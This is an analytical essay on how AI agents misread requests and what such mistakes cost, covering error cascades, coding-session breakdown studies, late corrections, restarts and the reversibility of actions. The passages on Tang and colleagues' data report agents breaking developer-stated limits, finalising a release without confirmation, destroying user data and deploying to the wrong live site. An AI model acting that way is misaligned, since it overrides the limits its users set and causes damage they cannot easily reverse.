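A run that goes wrong early can contain dozens of later mistakes, and the most visible ones may not be what caused the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For the software and terminal runs, an AI model then sorted 6,967 mistakes into *root* faults, which start a new problem, and *cascade* faults, which follow from an earlier one.

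Many failed commands in a log may result from one false belief several steps earlier. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. The AI model classed 69% of reasoning errors as root faults, compared with 46% of planning errors and 35% of faulty actions. Root faults became less common as runs went on, falling from 58% of mistakes in the first third to 39% in the last.

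Mistakes tended to cluster. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Hard tasks also produce clusters of mistakes, so this doesn't prove that each wrong step caused the next, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain error rates 11 to 14 times higher.

In runs with an identifiable first mistake, agents failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. In about 43% of failed runs, however, the annotators could find no single point where the run went wrong.

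The study also leaves out many misreadings that matter here. Annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. An agent that had no guide to consult and assumed calendar quarters might have made no mistake by this standard, but its report would be just as useless to the manager. The 88 categories of mistake included misreading the goal and guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking. Annotators found no cases of the second, perhaps because benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions.

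Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of those runs. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because in software engineering a failing test or an error message can lead an agent to correct a mistake it hadn't noticed. A query for the wrong quarter produces no error message, so the manager's agent wouldn't get that feedback.

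## What records of real coding sessions show

The agents in those benchmarks worked alone. In ordinary use, the person who delegated the job can object to the result, so logs of real sessions can show how soon people catch a misreading and what they lose because of it. Nearly all the public evidence comes from programming, where people took up agents first.

### Breakdowns that developers complained about

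Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to search each session for breakdowns, points where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted and the developer then objected. In a second pass, the same model discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

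In the most common kind of breakdown, at 38%, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated. The misread intentions mentioned earlier came second, at 26.95%, or about 4,300 cases. (A breakdown could have more than one label.) In 44% of the misreadings, the model labeled the cause as a gap in the request. One developer asked why a slide was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to a squarer format, but the developer had only asked for an explanation and wanted the whole presentation in widescreen.

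Few breakdowns did lasting harm. In 90.50% of cases, the developer lost only effort or some trust in the agent. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 0.07%, or 11 cases, the damage was hard to reverse.

The first of these figures is less reliable than it looks. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 of the breakdowns, and the model matched their agreed answer on severity only 64% of the time, its lowest rate for any label. The model was supposed to choose "effort or trust only" if the agent's mistake never reached the project's code, but it chose this for the infinite-scrolling mistake described earlier, which did reach the code.

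The label "only effort" also covers any amount of lost effort, from retyping one sentence to losing an afternoon. The 90.50% suggests that, in the earlier formula, *u* (the work of undoing things) and *k* (the loss that nobody can recover) are usually close to zero, but it doesn't measure the discarded work or the developer's time.

Tang and colleagues give no severity figures for misreadings alone, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They report that 25% of faulty implementations, where the agent attempted the right task but wrote incorrect code, did some damage. These make up about 720 of the 1,372 damaging cases. The remaining 650 or so came from the other 13,200 breakdowns, about 5% of which did damage. If misreadings are typical of that group, they do damage about a fifth as often as faulty implementations.

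Most of the 11 worst cases involved an agent crossing a limit the developer had stated, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. These look more like failures to follow instructions than misreadings. In at least one less clear case, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user data. The model labelled this as breaking a stated rule, but the developer seems to have spelled out the rule only after the data was gone, presumably because keeping the existing users had seemed too obvious to mention.

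Only 9% of the breakdowns reached a resolution that was visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. The method almost guarantees a low rate of self-correction, because Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer objected. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that agents rarely catch their own misreadings. If the manager's agent noticed that it had the wrong quarter and started again before the manager looked, data of this kind would not include the mistake.

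### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found much more friction. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users of a tool that records an agent's actions alongside the code the user kept. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Interruptions made up only about 4.5 percentage points of this, and the rest was pushback after the agent had finished.

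Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, about a ninth of the pushback rate in *SWE-chat*, even though more than two thirds of their command-line sessions came from an earlier release of the same collection. The two teams counted different things. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately, and their definition of pushback includes reports that something is broken and changes of direction. Tang and colleagues kept only well-supported episodes, and several complaints about one problem could form a single episode. The *SWE-chat* rate also relies on a small language model that agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

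The two estimates of how often real sessions run into trouble differ by almost a factor of ten, and neither is a rate of misreadings. By Tang and colleagues' figures, developers complained about a misreading in roughly one command-line turn in 80. Misreadings happened at least that often, since the figure leaves out those that nobody mentioned.

Baumann and colleagues also traced each line of code the agents wrote. Of those lines, 59.4% survived into the user's commits, the versions of the code that a programmer decides to save. Users deleted about 30% before committing. Some of the deleted code must have come from misreadings, but programmers also delete code because it has bugs or because they only wanted a draft to see whether an idea works. In the April 2026 release, which had fewer than a third as many sessions, 44.3% of lines survived, so the survival rate depends a good deal on whose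 sessions are in the sample.

### How long an agent works before the user can react

Most discarded work probably took little time, because most turns are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds. In *SWE-chat* the median was about 20 seconds, and nine turns in ten ended within a minute and a half. A misreading in a typical turn does little more harm than it would in chat, because the agent wastes under a minute and the user corrects it in the next message.

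In Anthropic's data, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, although the figure then fell somewhat. In *SWE-chat*, which runs to September 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. A programmer who sends 50 prompts a day would get a turn that long about once a month.

In *SWE-chat*, prompts asking the agent to write or change code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes, far above the median. The average and the median may not cover exactly the same sessions, but a gap that wide implies that the few long turns take up most of the agents' working time. If misreadings waste work in proportion to turn length, most of the waste will come from those turns too.

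In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed in June 2026, a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. When Claude made most of the decisions, the number rose to about 16. An agent therefore tends to work longest when the user has left it the most decisions, which also gives it the most chances to guess wrong. Experts have some protection because they were better at rescuing sessions that hit trouble. Of those sessions, 15% of the experts' ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4% of the novices'.

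More recent data from OpenAI suggest that people are delegating larger jobs and running more of them at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile started about 71 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Over the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

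Agents are also finishing more long jobs without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports OpenAI's estimates for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 46% of them without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An agent may need far less time than a person, but someone running three agents at once can't follow them all closely, so a misunderstanding may take longer to notice even if individual runs get no longer.

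### Do agents ask more often than users interrupt?

A long turn is less risky if the agent stops to ask when it is unsure. Anthropic's autonomy study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that its questions increase faster than interruptions as tasks become more complex. In Baumann and colleagues' data, however, interruptions were more common than questions. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%.

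The two studies roughly agree about interruptions, which Anthropic puts at 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones. They differ about how often agents ask questions, probably because they count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only the times the agent used a tool for offering the user structured options, which would leave out questions typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Agents in the whole collection called that tool about 8,600 times over 229,000 prompts, or just under 4%, which is consistent with this reading.

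Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and classify why it had stopped, and these stops include much more than requests for clarification. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. So Claude Code could easily stop more often than users interrupt it and still seldom ask what they meant. The studies also cover different users and months.

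Both numbers are small compared with the 46% of prompts in which users pushed back after the agent had finished. Users mostly correct an agent at the end of a turn, so the detection delay is usually the whole turn. A 20-second delay hardly matters, but in 55 minutes the agent may have done a lot of work based on the misreading.

Users seem especially ready to step in when the agent finishes a plan and moves on to carrying it out. That step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the agent's last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. At that point the user can read what the agent intends to do, and the agent has not yet changed any code.

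### Editors and the command line

The closest thing to a comparison between close and delegated work comes from Tang and colleagues. Some developers in their sessions used an agent inside a code editor, where they tend to work alongside it in small steps. Others used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over broader tasks. The case counts in the last two rows of this table were calculated from their published percentages.

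| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12,231 | 8,343 |
| Breakdowns per turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Share of breakdowns with a misreading | 28% | 24% |
| Share of breakdowns with damage | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Cases of damage to the wider project | 119 | 135 |
| Cases of damage outside the project | 15 | 34 |

Breakdowns were less than half as frequent per turn on the command line as in the editor, and slightly less likely to do damage. But the damage extended further, affecting the project or something beyond it about 20 times per 1,000 command-line sessions, compared with 11 times per 1,000 editor sessions. For example, an agent might deploy the wrong page to a live website or commit its work to the wrong branch (a separate line of development within the project).

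But command-line sessions also contain more turns, and the difference disappears when damage is counted per turn, with roughly 1.5 cases of wider damage per 1,000 turns on the command line and 1.7 in editors. Only damage outside the project, such as to a live service, was more frequent on the command line both per session and per turn. That finding rests on 34 cases in one setting and 15 in the other.

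The comparison can't show that delegation caused these differences, because the sessions also differed in agent, date and task. Claude Code accounted for 80% of the command-line sessions, while Cursor was the most common named agent in the editors. The command-line sessions were also more recent, and breakdowns became rarer over time in the data as a whole. Developers use command-line agents more often to deploy software, manage versions and call outside services, so those agents have more opportunities to damage something beyond the code. An editor agent with the same jobs might do just as much harm.

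The lower rate of breakdowns could be misleading. A developer who watches an editor agent make each change will notice small departures and complain about them, while one who checks only the finished work may notice fewer. The method may also have lowered the measured rate, because Tang and colleagues shortened the agent's output more heavily in longer sessions before GPT-5.4 read it, and the longest sessions were on the command line.

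The pattern still fits the idea that delegation increases the severity of mistakes more than their frequency. To test this, an experiment would have to give similar developers the same task and vary only how closely they watched the agent.

### Losses that leave no trace

Developers often deal with a misreading without saying anything. They close the session, edit the code themselves or throw it away. Tang and colleagues excluded such cases because they wanted evidence in the developer's own words. *SWE-chat* catches some of them by tracing code, which records deletions that nobody explained. But if a user abandons an agent's output entirely, the log never reaches the collection. Sessions in which an agent worked for an hour on the wrong feature and left nothing worth keeping are therefore among the most likely to be missing.

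A misreading that nobody noticed leaves even less evidence. If the manager had never opened the report, the log would contain a request, a finished report and no complaint. Misreadings probably go unnoticed less often in programming than in other fields. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, and that checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it.

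The figures for coding may therefore be a poor guide to office work, including how often agents take irreversible actions there. Anthropic had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls, almost half of them in software engineering, by agents that its customers had built. Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% figure is the share of calls, not runs, that are irreversible. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a run of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But they must cluster, since an agent that fixes bugs may go weeks without one while an agent that answers customers sends an email in every run. Anthropic could not link the calls into runs, so nobody can tell from this data how many runs end, like the manager's, with an email to colleagues.

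### A small typical loss and a thin tail

Records of real coding sessions are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a misunderstanding by an agent normally does far more harm than one in chat. The typical turn takes less than a minute and the user often objects straight away, so working this way is close to having a conversation. Damage to anything but the user's time and patience is uncommon.

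In the few serious cases that remain, the agent works for most of an hour on the wrong thing or damages something outside the project. Whether these cases outweigh the ordinary ones depends on how bad they are, which none of the studies measured. Suppose that each of the other 16,107 breakdowns in the data from Tang and colleagues took up five minutes of the developer's time. The 11 that did hard-to-reverse damage would then have to take up about 120 hours each to match that total. Recovering from a downgrade of some software packages probably doesn't take that long, but recovering from the destruction of a company's user data easily could.

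## Correcting an agent midway, or starting again

A user who sees an agent going wrong can correct it and let it continue, or discard the work and start again with a better request. If a correction midway saves most of the work, a long delay in noticing the error matters less than assumed in the argument. The delay may hardly matter at all if a new run takes almost no time or money.

### What a late correction recovers

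Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks, each missing a detail, from the collection that Pu and colleagues built. They gave each agent the incomplete request and supplied the detail partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent the message after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed, on average, with the complete request. For comparison, they also ran every task with the complete request from the start, and again without ever supplying the detail. They made three attempts at each with up to four models, for a total of 6,048 runs.

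The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas contains short jobs of 6 to 20 actions with software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. In the table, a missing goal means the request left the desired result unclear, and a missing input means it left out where to find the data. Each figure is the share of pairs of one model and one task in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

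| Benchmark and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
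| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a job did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. These jobs are short, so the 10% mark is the agent's first or second action. When the agent learned the goal at 30%, the success rate was down to 0.50, and from 70% on, learning it did not help.

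Gulati and colleagues describe inputs as losing their value more slowly than goals. This is plausible, since an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find out by looking, but the MCP-Atlas figures support it only weakly. Supplying the input at 10% raised success by 0.13, and at 30% by only 0.03, so most of the gain was gone by then, as it was for goals. The decline looks more gradual for inputs mainly because their gain was smaller to begin with.

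### Is a late correction worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never supplying it, but their results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. A goal supplied 90% of the way through still gave 0.71, compared with 0.46 with no correction.

The study also covered missing constraints and missing background knowledge, bringing the total to 22 results for the 70% and 90% marks. Of these, 12 are above the figure for no correction, 4 equal it and 6 are below it. Five of the six fall short by 0.08 or less, and the sixth shortfall comes from a single case out of five. Gulati and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the benefit declines without a sharp cutoff.

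A late correction can do harm. In one office task, the request for a budget report didn't mention that all figures had to be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the tables they had already made. This sometimes introduced rounding errors, and those agents then scored lower than agents that never learned of the requirement.

SWE-Bench Pro is an imperfect counterexample, though, because some of its tasks took only one action on average. For those tasks, the "90%" message arrived at the first action, like all the others, which makes late corrections look better than they are. These short tasks can't fully explain the result, because by the 90% mark the agents had taken an average of 10.4 actions that didn't appear in runs with the complete request, so many runs must have been well under way.

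The samples are too small to give any single figure much weight. The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 on MCP-Atlas is a drop from 14 of 18 cases to 9. The sample sizes are also hard to reconcile. Three models on 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks make 54 cases, but the sizes given for the four kinds of missing detail add up to 88. Some tasks must count under more than one kind, although a note in the paper rules this out.

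Gulati and colleagues tested which gains were too large to be explained by chance. The latest gain to pass was at 30%, and only for goals and constraints that the agent could not succeed without. With so few cases, a real gain at 70% could easily fail the same test.

They also found that models tended to agree on which tasks and timings went well, and take this as evidence that the effects of timing come from the tasks. But the models would agree to some extent even if timing made no difference, because some tasks are hard for all of them.

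### Can agents undo committed work?

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with the bound introduced earlier. Under this bound, the fraction of its original value that a correction keeps is at most the fraction of the work so far that doesn't depend on the missing detail. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo the work that does depend on it.

The SWE-Bench Pro results allow a rough check of the bound. Having the goal from the start raised success from 0.46 to 0.83, a gain of 0.37. Supplying it 90% of the way through gave a gain of 0.25, or 68% of that. If the bound held, at most 32% of the earlier actions could have depended on the goal, yet Gulati and colleagues argue that the goal shapes everything an agent does after the start. More likely, a larger share of the work depended on the goal and the agents redid it, since an agent can rewrite code as often as it needs to.

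Late corrections failed on MCP-Atlas even though some of the work was easy to undo. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file, but by the 90% mark every model had finished the job in JSON. Converting JSON to CSV usually takes a single command. Perhaps the agents held on to their first answer, as the chat models did in the experiments by Laban and colleagues, or perhaps some runs ended before the agent could use the message, though a real user could have written again.

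The amount of wasted work was also moderate. Between the 10% and 90% marks, the wasted share of earlier actions rose from zero to 21.7% on TheAgentCompany and from 38.4% to 52.9% on MCP-Atlas. In the earlier formula for the loss from a misreading, that would put *f*, the dependent share of the work, somewhere between a fifth and a half, compared with the 80% assumed for the manager's report. This way of counting waste probably overstates it, so the true share may be even lower.

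A restart with the missing detail amounts to a run with the complete request, so the experiment also shows roughly what a user gains by starting again. If a user notices a wrong goal 70% of the way through an MCP-Atlas task, correcting the agent leads to success in 39% of cases, while starting again leads to success in 80% and throws away at most 14 actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rates at that point are almost the same, at 81% for correcting the agent and 83% for starting again. For short jobs that affect nothing outside the agent's workspace, restarting looks like the better choice.

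### When agents asked for the missing detail

A correction comes earlier if the agent asks for it. In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, Gulati and colleagues gave three models, all since replaced by newer ones, a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions would have saved the sales manager's report: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?"

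The agents' prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information and an instruction to use the tool to get it, which makes it more surprising that Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals much too late. However, their evidence that an agent needs the goal within the first tenth of a run comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used TheAgentCompany. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through a run on TheAgentCompany gave a success rate of 0.11, compared with 0.12 when it was never supplied. Asking about the goal earlier might not have helped on those tasks either.

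GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Because both rates are low and the models differ in many other ways, this comparison provides little evidence about how much asking questions helps.

### What to keep and what to redo

A middle option between correcting an agent and starting again is to review the finished work and reuse what is still good. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) studies this as a choice between keeping, patching and discarding each finished step. The paper is about users who change their minds, but an agent faces the same choice after misreading a request.

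Chowdhury gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels and filtered the results by location, then by rating. The user then says they would rather be near the airport. The agent can keep the original search but has to redo the location filter. It also has to redo the rating filter, although the user said nothing about ratings, because that filter worked on a list of hotels in the wrong place.

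An agent that looks only at the rating filter can't tell this, because the step looks the same whether or not the location has changed. If it always keeps such steps, it will sometimes reuse an outdated list, and if it always redoes them, it will sometimes throw away good work. Chowdhury uses this argument to prove that no fixed rule that considers each step in isolation can always be safe and keep rework to a minimum. To do both, the agent needs to know what each step relied on.

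Chowdhury compared ways of handling a changed request in 1,080 travel-planning cases. Agents that ignored the change always answered the old request, and agents that reused every finished step were right only 67% of the time. Starting again always gave a correct answer, at an average cost of 119.15 in the benchmark's units. Keeping only the steps that were still valid was also always correct and cost 67.95, so starting again cost about 75% more.

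Those figures come from a program that had exact information about which steps were still valid. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible saving when it had to judge each step separately. It achieved 90%, even with the changes phrased less directly, when it only had to classify the user's change and an ordinary program worked out which steps were affected. The method depends on an accurate record of what each step relied on, and Chowdhury notes that it fails for tools with side effects that discarding a result can't undo.

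Another of Chowdhury's tests, which used 120 runs of GPT-5 with real tool calls, bears more directly on what users should do. Starting from scratch succeeded 11% of the time, as did continuing with the existing work and the whole conversation. Keeping the work but replacing the conversation with a note of what was done and what remained raised the success rate to 52%. The old conversation seems to have been the problem, which fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models do far better when they get everything in one message. The test is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the MCP-Atlas comparison, where a complete restart looked clearly best.

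Users of current tools can do this by hand. Visual Studio Code's guide *Get an agent back on track* recommends doing so when a conversation is full of conflicting instructions. The user opens a new chat on the same files and begins by stating the decisions made so far, the current state of the work and how to check the result. If the agent's approach is wrong but harmless, the guide suggests a short correction while the agent is still running. If an ambiguous request caused the problem, the user can edit that request and send it again, which also reverts the file changes that followed it.

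### When patching beats a fresh start

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when a damaged plan is worth patching. The theory concerns plans broken by events, such as a cancelled flight, but it applies to misreadings with little change. Patching takes more effort when more of the plan depends on the broken part, and it may leave a worse result than a fresh plan would. Starting again takes about the same effort however deep the damage is. So an agent should patch shallow damage and start again after deep damage, or give up if neither is worth the effort.

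Tewari also points out that other people may already rely on the old plan, and every change to it inconveniences them. A fresh plan usually changes more than a patch does, so it can be the wrong choice even when it takes less work and is otherwise better.

In an example with invented numbers, patching the manager's ten-page report means changing the dates and rerunning the script, which takes 5 minutes. The patched report may still contain a stray sentence about July, and dealing with such leftovers takes another 4 minutes on average. A completely new report takes 6 minutes. If nobody has seen the old one, the agent should start again, because 6 minutes is less than the average of 9 for patching.

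Now suppose colleagues have begun to work with the report, and each page that changes costs them 2 minutes. The patch changes three pages, and the new report changes all ten, because the agent writes new text and lays it out differently. Patching now costs 9 + 6 = 15 minutes and starting again costs 6 + 20 = 26. Tewari's formula gives the point at which the two are equal:

*s* = (*c* + *q* − *r*) / (*M* − *m*)

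Here *s* is the time each change takes from other people, *c* is the time patching takes, *q* is the loss of quality from patching, and *r* is the time starting again takes. A fresh start makes *M* changes and a patch makes *m*. In the example, the two options break even when *s* is (5 + 4 − 6) / (10 − 3), or about 26 seconds per page. If each changed page takes more of colleagues' time than that, the agent should patch.

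The amount of rechecking also depends on which actions use earlier results. If ten actions form a chain in which each uses the result of the one before, and a random one is wrong, the agent has to check 5.5 actions on average. If they form two separate chains of five, it has to check three on average. Misreadings tend to require more checking than a random error because they usually occur near the start of a chain, as when the agent used the wrong quarter in its first query.

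In Tewari's model, each patch makes the next one harder, until rebuilding is the better choice. This is an assumption, and it would not hold for a patch that tidies up the work. Tewari checked the mathematics with extensive simulations but did not test any agents, so the theory shows which quantities matter but not how large they are in practice.

One of its results leads to the objection that if making a new plan takes no effort and nobody else relies on the old one, the agent should start again every time something goes wrong.

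### The case that redoing work is cheap

On this view, people worry about wasted work because work used to be expensive. They hesitate to throw away a week of a colleague's effort, but an agent's work costs a few cents and discarding it offends nobody. The agent should therefore make its best guess, and the user should discard the result if it is wrong.

Falling prices give this view a good deal of support. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If agent work followed the average trend, a five-dollar run would cost about 38 cents after a year and 3 cents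 after two.

Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay. The rate of decline also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The trend also describes a fixed level of ability, but people tend to move to better models and longer jobs, so their bills may not shrink. Still, a job that an agent can do today will very likely cost much less to redo next year.

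When runs take little time and compute, an agent can also try several readings at once. The manager's agent could produce one report for the calendar quarter and one for the fiscal quarter and let the manager pick. This works only if someone or something first notices that "third quarter" has two meanings. Otherwise, an agent that runs the same ambiguous request five times may misread it the same way each time. On MCP-Atlas, agents with a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts in only 40% of cases, compared with 80% when they had the goal.

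A wrong draft can also be useful. People often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want, as the toothpaste shoppers may have done. The shoppers might have given no answer, or a wrong one, if they had been asked beforehand. Programmers delete about 30% of the code their agents write before saving it, and they may already be treating some of that code as this kind of draft.

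*How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* (2025) advises users to save their work, let the agent run for 30 minutes, and then either accept the result or start fresh. It adds that "starting over often has a higher success rate than trying to fix Claude's mistakes." One reader objected that this is easy for Anthropic employees to say because they don't pay for the computing themselves, but falling prices weaken that objection every year. The advice dates from mid-2025, and newer models may take corrections better. Starting over also helps with a misreading only if the user changes the request, since the same wording may cause the same mistake.

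### Do faults cost more the later people fix them?

Software engineers have a much older version of this dispute. For decades, textbooks have taught that a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix late in a project than early. As with agents, the reasoning is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code. Well-known charts show the cost rising 40-fold or even 100-fold before the software reaches its users.

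Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested this in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged when each fault entered the project, when they removed it and how long the work took. The researchers estimated the time per fault by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed.

They found much smaller increases than the charts show. A typical fault in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix during the first review of the requirements, 10 minutes when developers tested individual pieces of code, and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. The slowest tenth of those faults took at least 42 minutes during the requirements review and at least 126 minutes during whole-system testing. These differences were not statistically significant. The same was true of every other comparison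 in the study except one, which showed a threefold increase.

The evidence for the old belief is weak. Menzies and colleagues checked nine sources that another paper had cited in its support, and only one used data from real projects. The belief dates from 1976, when programmers used punch cards. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools, which make it easy to change code, may have removed the effect. Agents make changing code easier still, so the study is some evidence that redoing work takes little effort.

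The study doesn't rule out a smaller effect, however. Fix times varied so much that the study could have missed a real doubling or tripling. It also didn't account for the severity of faults. About a quarter were in documentation, such as comments and messages, and the average minor fault is a poor guide to what happens when a team builds the wrong thing.

All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work, colleagues inspect it and the team meets at least weekly. The teams removed 44% of faults before anyone wrote code. Fixing a fault late may have taken little effort because so many people had already checked the work it depended on. An agent that works alone for an hour on a misread request gets none of those checks.

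Finally, the data cover only the period before delivery, when a fault can waste the team's time but can't yet harm a customer. The equivalent for an agent is a report that is still a draft.

### What a fresh run doesn't save

Even if machine time were free, the manager would still lose the half hour of review and cleanup from the earlier estimate. A lower price doesn't make a run faster either, which matters to someone with a meeting in ten minutes.

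Starting again can add to the user's work. If the agent patches the report, the manager can compare it with the old version and check only what has changed. A new report may differ on every page, so the manager has to read all of it. If the agent produces several versions at once, the manager has even more to read, unless the agent labels each one at the top with the quarter it covers. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because neither Gulati and colleagues nor Chowdhury measured the user's time.

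The objection is therefore strongest where a person can check the result at a glance or a program can check it. A user who asked for a blue logo and got a green one loses almost nothing by trying again. But a lawyer who asked for a review of 200 contracts might read 90 pages of the summary before finding out that the agent applied the wrong country's law.

Redoing the work also doesn't undo changes the agent has already made outside its own files. The Anthropic advice begins with saving the current state, but restoring that state doesn't bring back an email or reverse a payment. A careless restart can make things worse by repeating such actions. If the manager's agent runs the whole job again, it will send colleagues a second report with a different total for the third quarter. Unless the email explains that the first report was wrong, they may not know which total to use.

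## Actions that can and cannot be undone

The fourth premise is that the user cannot undo some of what an agent does. People use "undo" for anything from pressing a key to apologising to a customer, so it helps to separate four grades of reversibility.

| Grade | Example | What the user still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Undone freely | An edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions | A few seconds |
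| Undone at a cost | A wrong update to a database with a nightly backup | Staff time, and whatever people entered since the backup |
| Compensated but not undone | A wrong report emailed to colleagues | Time spent on a correction and an apology, and some trust |
| Final | A deleted file with no copy, or a disclosed secret | The file, or the secrecy |

An action is *irreversible* here if the user cannot remove its effects. Sending the wrong email and permanently deleting a file are both irreversible, even though a quick correction may make the email nearly harmless.

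Researchers who have proposed similar scales disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives it as an example of an irreversible action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

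How much a correction can repair a mistaken email depends on what the email contains. If the manager's colleagues get the wrong sales total and a correction ten minutes later, they have lost very little. If an agent sends a patient's medical history to the wrong address, a correction can't undo the disclosure, because the recipient now knows the history. A leaked password falls in between, because its owner can change it to stop further use but can't take back anything that someone copied while it still worked.

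### The same command in different surroundings

Whether an action can be undone depends on more than the command. A deleted file can be restored in a few seconds if a backup exists, but without one the same command may destroy a year's work.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- Someone or something recorded that state in full before the action.
- The user can put it back without needing another person to step in.
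- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A change to the manager's dashboard may be hard or impossible to undo. The system may log that the total changed without storing the old chart, or only a database administrator may be able to restore it. And if a supplier has already read the wrong total and reduced a delivery, restoring a backup won't reverse the reduction.

A tool's name can also mislead. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. An AI reviewer that helped Waghmare and Sufi rated a browser search tool harmless because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

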